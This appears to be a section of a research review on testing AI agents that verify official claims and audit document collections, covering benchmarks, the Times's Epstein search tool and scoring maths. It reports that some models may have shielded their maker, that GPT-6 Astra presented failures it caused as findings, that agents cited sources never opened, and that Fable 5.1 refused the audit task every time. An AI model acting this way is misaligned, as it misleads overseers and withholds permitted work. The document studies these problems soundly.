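| The exact location, or the full query and its result | Page 41, road repair row, columns for both years |
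| The heading, unit and notes around the figure | "Cash payments, $ million, excluding bridges" |
| The binding | The city, payments, last year and this year, $ million, road repair without bridges |
| The calculation, with a source for each input | (36 − 37) / 37 = −2.7%, both inputs from page 41 |
| The result of each check, who or what made it, and any check left undone | A second reviewer confirmed the figures and their meaning. Nobody compared them with bank records |

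For a figure that the agent could not find, the record should instead list the places it searched, the search terms and the dates.

The saved copy preserves the evidence if a government changes or removes the page. It should come with a *hash*, a short code computed from the file's contents that will change if the contents are altered. Zhu and colleagues use one to confirm that their collection of filings has not changed.

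Software should write the record from the agent's actual requests and results as they happen. An agent that adds its sources afterwards can cite a plausible page it never opened, as happened in the Volkswagen paper. The software can also insert figures into the report directly from the saved results, so the agent doesn't have to retype them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues expect this would have prevented most of the misattributed numbers they found, though they did not test it.

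## Open-ended investigations of large document collections

An agent checking a mayor's claim about road repair has a specific figure to look for, but an agent in an open-ended investigation has no claim to start from. For example, it might receive a city's whole ledger, ten thousand invoices and the question "what happened to the road budget?" It might notice that payments to one contractor stop in April. It then has to notice that the invoices for May and June are missing, and decide whether this matters more than the hundred small discrepancies it has also found.

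An investigative report can be accurate and cite a source for every figure, yet leave out the most important fact in the files. A reader can catch a wrong verdict by checking the record it cites, but citations alone don't reveal what is missing. Evaluators also have trouble spotting omissions, because nobody has a complete list of what a large collection contains. They have to compare the agent's report with what human experts found, or with what experts think a good report should include.

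### A story with an assignment

*JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 130 tasks for 35 occupations, based on duties that workers said they would like to hand over to AI. For reporters, one such duty was checking reference materials for facts. In one task, the agent works for a Connecticut news outlet that is planning a front-page story on lead in drinking water and children's health.

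The agent receives test results from five water systems, a state report on lead in children's blood, a factsheet on the water crisis in Newark, notes from an interview with a doctor, and an email from the editor. The files contain several traps. The agent also has to find two federal documents online. Within an hour, it must write a two-page pitch, a workbook with three sheets of analysis, and a log that gives the source of at least 15 facts.

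| What the agent finds | What it should notice |
|---|---|
| State investigations of homes identified no water hazards | The water systems' own tests show raised lead levels, and the two methods measure different things |
| The doctor reports a 30% rise in referrals | The state's figures show a much larger rise in cases, so the 30% may describe one clinic |
| 5.6% of Connecticut children tested in 2017 had high blood lead | The federal data cover only 1,666 children that year, against 19,946 the next |
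| All five water systems serve high-risk cities | Five other high-risk communities are missing from the water data |
| A new federal rule lowers the limit for lead in water | The government has adopted the rule but does not yet enforce the new limit |

Li and colleagues score this task with eight checks that are together worth 60 points. Each check has several yes-or-no criteria, and the agent gets that check's points only if it meets all of them. For example, the ten-point check on the federal data requires the right figures for three years and a note about the small sample in 2017. An agent that left out the note but met every other criterion would score 50 of 60 points, or 83%.

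The checks mostly reward correct figures, though. None of them requires the agent to explain why the home investigations and the water tests disagree, or to compare the doctor's 30% with the state's figures. An agent could therefore get full marks without making the judgments an editor would worry about most. To pass one check, the workbook must reflect what looks like a mistake in the source. The water data mark Hartford as over the federal limit of 15 parts per billion in 2024, although its readings that year were 11.8 and 10.4.

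Claude Opus 4.7, running in Claude Code, did best on JobBench's 65 harder tasks with 45.9%, followed by GPT-5.5 in Codex with 42.7%. On the arts and media tasks, they scored 64.2% and 50.2%. That group has only five tasks, including the reporter's and three for technical writers, so its scores are poor estimates of how well agents investigate. Both models also have successors.

Scores were 26 to 31 percentage points higher on an easier set of tasks, where the files contain fewer conflicts and the agent doesn't need to search the web. These tasks also ask for fewer documents, so conflicting sources may account for only part of the difference.

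### Logs without an assignment

MessageBoardAuditBench, a benchmark from September 2026, gives the agent only a set of logs, whereas JobBench's editor tells the agent what the story is about. The logs come from a published investigation of an obscure German wiki that AI agents from OpenAI had used as a message board. The data consist of the wiki's content and site records, without the AI agents' transcripts. The benchmark's developers removed the labels that the human investigators had added, then asked the agents being tested to work out what had happened and why.

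The agents had no web access and could not delegate work to other agents. They had 10 minutes, 30 minutes or two hours to investigate and write a report of 2,500 to 3,000 words.

The developers extracted 40 findings from the human report and dropped two that the logs could not support. Claude Fable 5.1 then graded how well each AI report covered each of the remaining 38, from 0 to 1. To discount vague matches, the developers converted each grade into credit with the formula

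credit = max(2 × grade − 1, 0).

A grade of 0.8 earns 0.6, and a grade of 0.5 or less earns nothing. Fable also graded how well the summary at the top of each report conveyed the main story. Coverage of the findings makes up 70% of the final score and the summary 30%. A report graded 0.7 on every finding and on its summary would score 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 49%. An agent can therefore score near 50% without missing half the findings.

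The evidence that Fable graded the findings well is limited. The developers graded one report themselves, and 26 of the 30 grades they compared (87%) were within 0.1 of Fable's. But they had seen Fable's grades first and adjusted those they disagreed with, so the true agreement may be lower. The formula also doubles any error in grades above 0.5. The check on the summaries is more convincing. The developers graded 36 of them before seeing Fable's grades, and where they clearly preferred one summary to another, Fable agreed 91% of the time.

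They tested twelve models, with three runs at each time limit. The table gives the average scores of five.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 51.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 45.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 38.4% |

The best single run, by Claude Opus 5, scored 56.7%. Opus 5's safeguards handed the task to the weaker Opus 4.8 during two of the three 30-minute runs and all three two-hour runs, so its results are partly Opus 4.8's work. Fable 5.1 refused the task every time, so the developers could use it only as a grader. An audit office that relied on a single model could find partway through an investigation that the model won't do the work.

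More time usually raised scores. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 29% with 10 minutes, 38.8% with 30 minutes and 48.6% with two hours. But GPT-6 Astra and Muse Spark 1.3 did worse with two hours than with 30 minutes.

Coverage is a form of recall. It doesn't penalise an agent for false findings, and it gives no credit for true findings that the human investigators missed. An agent that reported many wild guesses alongside the right answers could still score highly, although the word limit restricts how many it could include. An auditor would also need to know the agent's precision, because a false finding can damage the person or institution it concerns.

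### What a fixed set of logs leaves out

A reader of the results objected that MessageBoardAuditBench measures reconstruction more than investigation. The agent receives all the evidence at the start and cannot ask for more. The reader pointed to an earlier audit of OpenAI involving METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, where much of the difficulty seemed to lie in noticing that the first batch of data was incomplete, asking for more, dealing with missing or forged logs, and revising the account as new evidence came in.

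The objection also applies to public records. In the road budget example, an agent could summarise the invoices perfectly but miss the explanation for the unspent money because it never asked for the missing invoices from May and June. Its score on a fixed set of files would not reveal this problem.

Another reader asked whether models would do better if they were given the human report's conclusions and asked only whether each was true. The developers expected models to do "quite well" on such questions but did not test this. They chose the open-ended task because they think deciding which findings to report is an important part of an audit. One developer guessed that agents are already good at collecting evidence once they understand the broad outline of an incident.

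In ClaimDB, small models gave the right verdict on about 80% of well-defined claims, which is consistent with this view. But the two tests use different data, models and scoring, so the gap between their scores does not measure how much harder an open question is. A direct comparison would give the same agents the same logs and ask for both a report and verdicts on a list of true and false findings.

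### Would a model protect its maker?

OpenAI's models often concluded that a group of AI agents had used the wiki, but they were much less likely than other companies' models to attribute the agents to an AI lab. An auditor could suspect OpenAI's models of protecting OpenAI.

To test whether OpenAI's models were shielding OpenAI, the developers replaced "OpenAI" and "GPT" throughout the logs with "Anthropic" and "Claude", and swapped the agents' Microsoft internet addresses for Amazon ones. They compared how well models covered six findings about where the agents came from and how OpenAI responded. If OpenAI's models were shielding the company, they should have named the lab more readily when it appeared to be Anthropic.

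The developers found no statistically significant bias toward a model's own maker on average. However, GPT-5.6 Sol's coverage of the six findings rose from 15% to 24% when the logs pointed to Anthropic. The overall pattern fits a simpler explanation, that OpenAI's models require more evidence before they name any lab. This caution may be reasonable, since one developer did not think the logs clearly pointed to a leak from OpenAI.

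However, changing the names does not rule out bias. A reader suggested that GPT-6 Astra may have recognised its own writing style in the messages and chosen not to incriminate itself. Having a different model paraphrase the messages would help test this. The developers disagreed about whether the models were covering up the source, and on average put the chance at about 5%.

Even if the difference between the companies' models has an innocent cause, an auditor who used only OpenAI's models on these logs would have been more likely to get a report that did not name a lab. Running models from several companies would at least reveal the disagreement.

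### Choosing what to report

GPT-6 Astra scored low partly because its original report left out facts that it had probably found in the logs. When the developers asked for a longer report of 5,000 words, its coverage of the findings rose by 6 percentage points, and the next largest gain among the models they tried this with was 3 points. But 6 points of coverage add only about four points to the combined score, less than half of Astra's gap to GPT-5.6 Sol.

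The original word limit was also tighter than the developers intended. They based it on the length of the human report, but the agent counting its words stopped partway through. The relevant part of the human report has about 5,000 words of prose, nearly twice as many as the AI reports. Some omissions therefore result from the limit rather than the models' judgment, although any auditor writing for busy readers faces a limit.

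Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, found similar weaknesses when it tested models on its own work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, including designing charts, planning research and writing short reports. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would and had one attempt without human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse when they had to design experiments or interpret results.

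GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 led that round, meeting 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the tested models' output length limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). An auditing agent that searches a contracts portal with a faulty query could similarly report that a city has published no contracts. An agent needs to check whether its own method caused a gap in the evidence before it reports the gap as a finding.

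*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six newer models tested in November met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. In research tasks, the models struggled to pick out the key findings. The six included the top two models on Epoch's index of general ability, so a high rank on general benchmarks does not mean that a model can do this work to a professional standard. The tasks and standards come from one organisation, so the results may not apply to an audit office.

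### A search tool for reporters

*Epstein Files Engine* (Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that The New York Times built to search records about Jeffrey Epstein, the financier who died in prison in 2019 while facing federal sex-trafficking charges. The newspaper left the choice of what to report to its journalists. The US Justice Department released the records on January 30, 2026. By the newspaper's count, they included about three million pages of PDFs, 1.1 million emails, 200,000 pictures and more than 1,000 recordings.

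A reporter can ask in plain English what the files contain about a person and what is new. A language model turns the question into SQL queries on three collections:

- The Epstein records, including earlier releases and captions that another model wrote for images inside the PDFs.
- The Times's own archive.
- Headlines about Epstein from other news organisations.

The agent runs the queries separately and combines the results in a report with citations and a section on existing coverage. The evidence comes from the records, while press articles show the reporter what others have already published. This reduces the risk of mistaking repeated coverage for corroboration, but it also treats novelty as a measure of importance, even though a new document can be trivial and an old one may have been misunderstood.

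The queries, too, can miss relevant pages. One example query that Nguyen and colleagues published searches for a person's name or a variant of it, so it would miss a page that uses an unexpected nickname or one where faulty text extraction has garbled the name.

### Removing duplicates

The government released many pages more than once, sometimes as a new scan or with a new reference number. To keep old material from looking new, the Times built a program called Diff, which gives each pair of pages a similarity score:

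score = (text similarity + visual similarity + 1) / 3

Text similarity compares the meaning of the words, and visual similarity compares the pattern of light and dark on the page. The constant 1 lets the program handle blank pages. Diff flags two pages as duplicates if their score is at least 0.92. Suppose two people filled in the same form, and the pages have a visual similarity of 0.98 and a text similarity of 0.85. Their score is (1 + 0.98 + 0.85) / 3 ≈ 0.94, so Diff would flag the pages as duplicates even though they are about different people.

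After the investigation, one person labelled a sample of 400 pairs, which Nguyen and colleagues used to estimate how Diff performs at different thresholds.

| Threshold | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 64% | 26% |
| 0.92 (used by the Times) | 28% | 86% |
| 0.80 | 8% | 100% |

The Times chose the threshold of 0.92 by hand while reporters were using the system. This removed most of the duplicates. However, about 630,000 pages had a match above the threshold, and a precision of 28% implies that roughly 450,000 of those matches were not true duplicates. The estimate is rough, partly because the annotator could not classify some of the pairs.

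The published example query leaves out pages that Diff has flagged, so a reporter who asked only for new material could have missed some of them. The most worrying cases are copies of one page with different redactions, since a name blacked out in one copy may be visible in the other. Nguyen and colleagues consider these pairs the most useful and the easiest to miss. An agent that removes duplicates should therefore keep the flagged pages available and tell the reporter how many it has hidden.

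### Published stories and unknown errors

The Engine opened to reporters on February 9, ten days after the release. By mid-June more than 100 journalists had asked it 4,500 questions. About 60 of these led to detailed reports, and at least 20 of the reports contributed to published stories, including articles on Epstein's childhood and his connections at Harvard. Reporters also used it to trace money, reconstruct who had met whom, and look for coded language.

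The Times told its reporters not to trust the Engine's statistics, to check every finding against the cited documents, and to add their own reporting. The warning about statistics makes sense because agents make mistakes when they write database queries.

The published stories are good evidence that the Engine helped reporters find leads, but they can't be used to estimate its error rate. Reporters checked the findings before publication, so the accuracy of the articles mostly reflects their work. The 40 or so reports that did not lead to a story can't all be counted as errors either. Some may have been wrong, while others may have been correct but unimportant or impossible to confirm. Nguyen and colleagues write that most leads did not pass the newspaper's verification, but they don't give the reasons.

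The number of important documents the Engine missed is also unknown. The developers, who worked for the Times, did not compare reporters who used the Engine with those who did not, or test how much the newspaper's archive and the outside headlines contributed. A newsroom that wanted an error rate could record why reporters drop each lead and have people read a random sample of the pages the agent never returned.

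## Designing and scoring a test of the whole task

To measure an agent's error rate, an evaluator needs claims with known answers, and the agent has to do the whole task, from interpreting the claim to explaining the verdict. No published benchmark appears to test the whole task with real official claims and live public records.

### How close existing benchmarks come

Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, searched more than 1,300 papers for benchmarks that could help a government decide whether to use an agent. They looked for five features:

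- The benchmark tests a process, in which later steps depend on earlier ones.
- The tasks and data are realistic.
- The tasks occur in the public sector or have to meet its requirements.
- The results include what the agent costs to run.
- The results include a measure of fairness, such as whether the agent works equally well for different groups.

No benchmark had all five. Only eight were both process-based and specific to the public sector, covering areas such as courts and logistics. About 21% of the papers reported cost and 2% reported fairness, and only one reported both.

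A language model did most of the sorting, and some of its labels were unreliable. Rystrøm and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On whether a benchmark was process-based, alpha was 0.29 between the model and human labellers, and 0.63 among the humans. On whether it was realistic, the figures were 0.58 and 0.73. In a sample that people also labelled, the model classed 27% of the papers as process-based and the people classed 9%, so some of the eight may not qualify. But the model also found fewer public-sector benchmarks than the people did (15% against 24%), so it may have missed others. The main finding is more secure than the count of eight, because the model agreed well with people about cost and fairness, and few papers reported either.

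The review dates from January 2026, so it doesn't cover later benchmarks. Some other tests come closer to checking official claims, but each leaves out part of the task. ClaimDB's claims come from a model instead of an official. *TSVer* (Strong and Vlachos, 2025) uses 304 real claims from 41 fact-checking organisations, but supplies a prepared database of 400 time series. AVeriTeC has 4,568 real claims, but its evidence comes from the general web, according to *OpenFC* (2026). *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) uses PolitiFact's ratings as the correct answers, so it measures agreement with fact-checkers.

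The nearest match is *Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?* (Kannan, Banafar and colleagues, 2026), which examines promises that companies made before going public. People compared 1,000 of these promises with the companies' later filings. Eight models then judged the same promises from passages of filings and web pages. The table gives the results for two of the models.

| Outcome | People | Gemma 4 31B | GPT-6 Luna |
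|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered | 36.9% | 50.7% | 20.8% |
| Partially delivered | 29.6% | 7.7% | 24.8% |
| Not delivered | 3.1% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| Reversed | 0.7% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Indeterminate | 29.7% | 25.3% | 40.4% |
| No valid judgment | – | 13.9% | 13.6% |

The models agreed with the people on 18% to 44% of the claims. Answering "delivered" every time would have scored 37%. People found that companies had either failed to deliver on or reversed a total of 38 claims, but GPT-6 Luna gave either verdict only four times, so it caught at most four of them.

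This test also doesn't cover the whole task. Each model received up to eight passages that software had already retrieved, so the search may have caused some of the misses. The claims are about the future, and the filings come from the companies themselves. Testing an agent on official claims would still require a new benchmark.

### Sampling real claims

The evaluator must first decide which claims the test should represent, such as all the statistical statements in a city's press releases over six months, and then draw a random sample. People, rather than a model, should identify the claims. When Kannan and colleagues asked ten models to find claims in full filings, fewer than 18% of any model's selections matched a claim people had marked. Nine of the ten models were worst at finding claims about a company's organisation and culture, so a sample chosen by a model would probably under-represent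 those claims.

Taking claims from fact-checking websites is easier, but journalists tend to pick statements that look doubtful. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes 200 claims from a fact-checking competition, of which 46.5% were false. People judged only 3.8% of the IPO claims undelivered or reversed. Neither figure is the base rate for official claims. All the companies in the IPO test published letters from their founders or chief executives, which may make their claims unusually aspirational, and a broken promise is different from a false statement of fact. But the gap shows how much the source of the claims can affect the test.

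A random sample has few false claims if the base rate is low. At a base rate of 5%, the evaluator would need to check 4,000 claims to find 200 false ones. The evaluator can check fewer claims by using a random sample to estimate the base rate and the false alarm rate, then adding false claims from audit reports and official corrections to measure recall. Somebody has already caught these added claims, so they may be easier to detect than those nobody has found yet. The evaluator should therefore report recall on them separately.

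Altering numbers in true claims is cheaper still, but the changes can give themselves away, as the odd decimals did in FinVerBench.

The test also needs claims that are misleading and claims that the records cannot settle. The invented city could supply all four kinds.

| Kind | Claim | Right result |
|---|---|---|
| True | "The council approved $48 million for road repair" | Supported |
| False | "We paid contractors $48 million for road repair" | Contradicted |
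| Misleading | "We raised road repair spending 20%, to $48 million" | Supported for the budget, contradicted for payments |
| Unanswerable | "Crews filled 300 potholes in June", when June's work log is missing | Not enough information |

*Show Your Work* (2026) includes 125 questions about company filings whose correct answer is "not found" because the supplied pages don't contain the requested figure. An evaluator could do the same for official claims by giving the agent two versions of the records, one with the necessary document and one without it. An agent that always abstains or never abstains would get at least one version in every pair wrong.

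### Settling the answers

Two experts should then check each claim independently. Each writes down how they read the claim, which records they used, the calculation and the verdict. If they disagree, a third expert looks at the records and decides. The experts should not see a fact-checker's ruling or the agent's answer, since either could influence them.

If two experts each check all 1,000 claims and each check takes three hours, the work takes 6,000 hours in total, or about three years of full-time work for one person. An evaluator will be tempted to let models do some of the checking.

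*VADE* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses models for almost all of this work. It builds analysis tasks from public sources in finance, law and other fields. One agent writes a reference answer, and another must derive the answer from the same evidence without seeing the reference. A third agent compares the two answers and investigates any difference. These checks showed that 5.9% of the candidate tasks in finance and 16.2% of those in law were themselves faulty.

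Two agents, or two experts, can agree on a wrong answer because they share an assumption. If both experts wrongly assume that "road repair" excludes bridges, they will agree on the wrong total. VADE's third agent therefore goes back to the evidence and checks the assumptions that the two answers share. The third expert should do the same for a sample of the claims on which the first two agreed.

VADE writes each question after verifying the answer, and drops candidates whose sources don't support a single answer. An evaluator testing agents on official claims can't choose the wording this way, because the official has already chosen it. Dropping ambiguous claims would make the test easier than the real task, so the evaluator should keep them and accept either a verdict for each plausible reading or an abstention that explains the ambiguity.

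### Freezing the records and limiting memory

A record can change between the day the experts read it and the day an agent does. The evaluator should therefore save the documents and test every agent on the same copies, as Zhu and colleagues did for NumTrace.

The saved collection should include more than the right documents, because otherwise the search would be too easy. Along with the adopted budget, it should hold the draft budget, the accounts of the city's water company, and press coverage of the mayor's speech. The evaluator can also run a smaller test on the live portals to find out whether the agent can handle broken search forms and missing pages, though those results will be harder to reproduce.

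Each claim needs a cut-off date, so the agent can't use evidence from after the official spoke. Date filters in search engines are not enough, because they sometimes let later pages through, according to earlier work cited in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026). The same paper warns that the evidence in some fact-checking datasets comes from the article that gives the ruling, so a model can copy the answer. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) examines a related problem, in which an agent searching the web finds the test question together with its answer. The evaluator should block fact-checking sites, keep the test claims private, and search the agent's logs for both kinds of leak.

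An agent may also have learned the answer in training. Using recent claims reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 901 claims from fact-checks published between October and December 2025. Each model wrote a fact-check of each claim from memory, and the paper compared its evidence with the evidence in the human fact-check. For 17% to 29% of the claims, the two matched closely enough to suggest that the model had already learned most of what it needed.

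Many of these new claims repeated old rumours or depended on facts that had long been public. Officials can likewise make new statements about a budget from three years ago, so the age of the evidence matters as well as the age of the claim.

Models scored up to 11 points higher on the claims they may have known, on a 100-point scale that averages performance across the possible verdicts. Part of that gap could be because these claims were easier in other ways. The method for identifying them is also approximate. On a sample of 180 claims, the two versions based on similarity of meaning agreed with human judges 76% and 82% of the time.

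An evaluator can run each agent once without tools. If the agent produces the right figures for a claim, the evaluator should report it separately, because a correct answer on that claim is weak evidence that the agent can find and read a record.

### Scoring the verdict, evidence and explanation

A single score doesn't show where an agent fails. In Strong and Vlachos's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right verdict on 64% of claims, but its written justifications scored only 47 out of 100. The two scales differ, so the gap doesn't directly measure how often the model was right by luck, but a reader would want to know both numbers.

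VADE uses what Chen and colleagues call a scoring contract, which lists what an answer must contain, which equivalent answers to accept, and which mistakes make an answer fail outright. A contract for the mayor's claim could look like this.

| Part | Required | Fails outright |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Supported for the budget, contradicted for payments | "Supported" without qualification |
| Evidence | The adopted budgets and year-end accounts for both years | A news article as the only source for the payments |
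| Explanation | Payments fell from $37 million to $36 million, with the meaning of "spending" stated | A cause for the fall that no record supports |

The last mistake is common. One VADE task concerned SouthState, a US bank whose reserve for bad loans rose 33% in six months. The models had to say whether this meant its loans had become riskier. It did not, because total loans had grown 39%, so the reserve had fallen from 1.37% to 1.31% of loans. All six models got this right, but each added a claim of its own. Three attributed the larger reserve to the bank's acquisitions, a cause the sources did not establish. Across the finance tasks, 86% of failed answers contained an unsupported fact or inference.

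An evaluator should report separate scores for the verdict, the evidence and the explanation, and also the share of claims on which all three were right, because an auditor can publish an answer only if all three are right.

Models can do much of the grading. In VADE, two models grade each item and a third settles disagreements. On 60 answers that people also graded, the models matched the people on 96.7% of the items. But a typical contract has about 20 items, and an answer passes only if it passes all of them. If disagreements were independent, the models and the people would agree on every item in only about 51% of answers (0.967²⁰). Real disagreements probably cluster in a few difficult answers, which would make the true figure higher. People should still review a sample of whole answers as well as individual items.

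### Repeating the runs

An agent can give different answers when it checks the same claim more than once, so running it once per claim measures its average accuracy but not whether an auditor can rely on its answer to a particular claim.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently 18 models answered 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants, their average fell to 86%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. For the weakest model, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently was 80 percentage points.

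These figures do not predict how consistent an agent will be in an audit. Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model had failed, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and the models were tested without tools. An audit has more steps at which two runs can differ, although an agent that checks its own work may catch some of its errors. The same method would work for official claims, with variants that change the wording or the order of the documents but not the right answer. The paired framing test could use the same claims.

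With four wordings and five runs of each, the evaluator gets 20 answers per claim. At 20 cents a run, about what Thucy cost for a messy claim, 1,000 claims would cost $4,000, which is little compared with 6,000 hours of expert time. The evaluator can sort the claims into those that the agent always gets right, sometimes gets right and always gets wrong. A majority vote over several runs helps with some claims in the middle group, but not when the agent makes the same mistake every time, such as mistaking the budget for payments.

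### Checking the test itself

A benchmark can mark a correct answer wrong, as ClaimDB may when its reference queries are faulty. Evaluators should check for these errors before comparing agents.

VADE reviews each finished task in two ways. In the *validity review*, a reviewer sees only what the tested agent will see, and judges whether the question makes sense, has one answer, and can be answered with the permitted tools before the cut-off date. In the *consistency review*, another reviewer sees everything and checks whether the question, the reference answer and the scoring contract agree.

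| Returned at first review | Finance | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Validity review | 22% | 7% |
| Consistency review | 47% | 38% |

The most common cause of repairs was a contract that didn't fit its question, for example by requiring something the question had not asked for. After the repairs, two people with finance backgrounds reviewed 186 tasks and found that 93.5% needed no substantive change. Nine of the 12 faulty tasks had unfair scoring, so reviewing only the questions would miss most of the remaining problems.

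The scoring software also needs checking. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchGuard, which asks a language model to find conflicts between the four parts of a test task: the instructions, the reference solution, the scoring script, and the computer environment in which the agent works.

In ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data analysis tasks that experts had reviewed, BenchGuard found 12 defects that the benchmark's creators later confirmed. The instructions for one task named a file to analyse, but the reference solution used a different one. Another task required a list of drugs in a standard chemical notation, but the scoring script checked for their ordinary names, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail.

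Tu and colleagues also ran BenchGuard on 50 biology tasks in which experts had identified 24 problems. Five models together found 20 of them (83%), and the best single model found 13. The whole check cost $14.38. But the five models produced 383 findings, many of them duplicates or minor points, so an expert still has to sort them. BenchGuard also found a problem the experts had not recorded, a reference solution that dropped two samples, a step the instructions did not mention.

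To check a test of official claims, the evaluator could give BenchGuard the claim, the experts' answer, the scoring contract and the frozen records. It might flag that the experts' total omits bridges when the claim includes them, or that the script accepts "$36 million" but rejects "$36.0 million". BenchGuard's developers have not tried it on this kind of material. The evaluator should fix such errors before seeing the agents' scores, because fixing them afterwards could favour one agent. If a new error appears later, the evaluator should correct it and rescore every agent.

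### How many flags would be right

Suppose an agent has a recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10%. In a test where half of the claims are false, 90% of its flags will be right. The table shows its expected results on 1,000 claims of which only 50 are false.

| | Half the claims false | 5% false | 5% false, fewer false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| False claims caught | 450 of 500 | 45 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
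| Correct claims flagged | 50 of 500 | 95 of 950 | 9.5 of 950 |
| Precision | 90% | 32% | 83% |

At a 5% base rate, about two out of three flags are wrong. Improving the agent's recall would barely help, since catching all 50 false claims would raise precision to only 34%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1% would raise it to about 83%.

An evaluator can work out the precision for any base rate *b* from the recall *r* and the false alarm rate *f*:

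precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

A benchmark made from fact-checkers' claims can therefore be useful for measuring recall and the false alarm rate, but the agent's precision on it will be far higher than on routine press releases. The formula also assumes that the claims in the test are as hard as the ones the agent will check in practice.

A small test can't establish that the false alarm rate is low, even if the agent raises no false alarms, as with Claude Sonnet 4 on the 43 clean accounts in FinVerBench. The *Wilson interval* gives a range of rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. When there are no false alarms in *n* cases, the top of the 95% interval is

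*z*² / (*n* + *z*²), where *z* = 1.96.

For 43 cases, the top of the interval is 3.84 / 46.84 ≈ 8.2%. At that rate, the agent would wrongly flag about 78 of the 950 correct claims, and its precision would be 37% instead of 100%. To lower the top of the interval to 1%, the evaluator would need 381 correct claims with no false alarms.

Recall is uncertain too. If an agent catches 45 of 50 false claims, the interval for its recall runs from 79% to 96%, so another agent that catches 42 is not clearly worse. Like McNemar's test, these calculations assume that the claims are independent.

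An overall rate can also hide unequal treatment. Suppose the agent wrongly flags 1% of 750 correct claims by large agencies and 9% of 250 correct claims by small towns, whose records are mostly scans. The overall false alarm rate is only 3%, but three quarters of the false alarms involve small towns. To meet the fairness criterion of Rystrøm and colleagues, the evaluator should report the rates by type of institution, and by political party where the sample is large enough.

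### Setting the threshold

If an agent gives a probability for each verdict, it can flag more or fewer claims depending on the threshold set for flagging. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but also reduces recall. The right balance depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

Let *p* be the probability that a claim is false, *A* the cost of a false accusation, and *M* the cost of missing a false claim. If the agent has to choose between flagging a claim and passing it, flagging is cheaper on average when

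(1 − *p*)*A* < *pM*, which is the same as *p* > *A* / (*A* + *M*).

If a false accusation is four times as bad as a miss, the agent should flag a claim only when it is more than 80% likely to be false. The threshold drops to 20% if a miss is four times as bad as a false accusation.

The agent can also abstain and refer the claim to a person, for a penalty *C*. It should then flag the claim if *p* is above 1 − *C*/*A*, pass it if *p* is below *C*/*M*, and abstain in between. If the penalties are 20 for a false accusation (*A*), 5 for a miss (*M*) and 1 for a human check (*C*), these thresholds are 0.95 and 0.2.

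| Probability that the claim is false | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|
| Below 20% | Pass |
| 20% to 95% | Abstain and ask a person |
| Above 95% | Flag |

If the penalty for a human check were more than 4 units, abstaining would never have the lowest expected penalty. The agent should report whether it abstained because a record was missing or because it could not determine how to read one, since a person can often resolve the second problem.

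The institution has to judge the costs, and the result depends on how accurate the probabilities are. If an agent gives each of a set of claims a 95% chance of being false, about 95% of them should be false. Models' reported confidence scores are often not accurate in this sense, and Tu and colleagues warn that BenchGuard's are not. The evaluator should therefore use some of the test claims to choose the threshold and the rest to measure the error rates.

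*PRIME* (2026) illustrates the trade-off in a test of agents that may approve an action only if a document meets certain conditions. Screening the agents' judgments before accepting them cut wrong approvals from 4.6% of tasks to 0.8%, but it also lowered the score for useful, supported results from 57.5 to 55.1. The 0.8% is two tasks out of 240, with a confidence interval of 0.2% to 3.0%.

How much each kind of error matters can also change which agent is best. *Read and Ignore* (2026) tested ten models in invented public-service scenarios. In an example of how an agency might use the results, it selected one of the least productive models because none of the files written by that model contradicted the records or consisted of boilerplate.

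## What dependable use by auditors, journalists and governments requires

Public bodies already use AI on contracts, invoices and inspection notes, without waiting for a test of the whole task. Their experience so far suggests that, besides an accurate agent, an office needs complete and genuine records and reviewers with the time and authority to overrule the agent.

### AI in public audit

Heyaca and Pallotta, in *The state of artificial intelligence in public audit* (2026), consulted 15 audit institutions for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. They found that institutions were experimenting with AI to spot anomalies, process documents and predict risks, but adoption was at an early stage, with a gap between pilot projects and routine use.

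The OECD's *Anti-corruption & public integrity* page describes several government tools. Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts has an assistant, ChatTCU, that retrieves case information and summarises findings for its auditors. Lithuania's Special Investigation Service developed a machine-learning tool to help officers decide which EU-funded cases to examine first, and the city of Bogotá uses another to flag risky contracts. Most of these tools search for documents or rank cases, and people draw the conclusions. The OECD gives no error rates for them.

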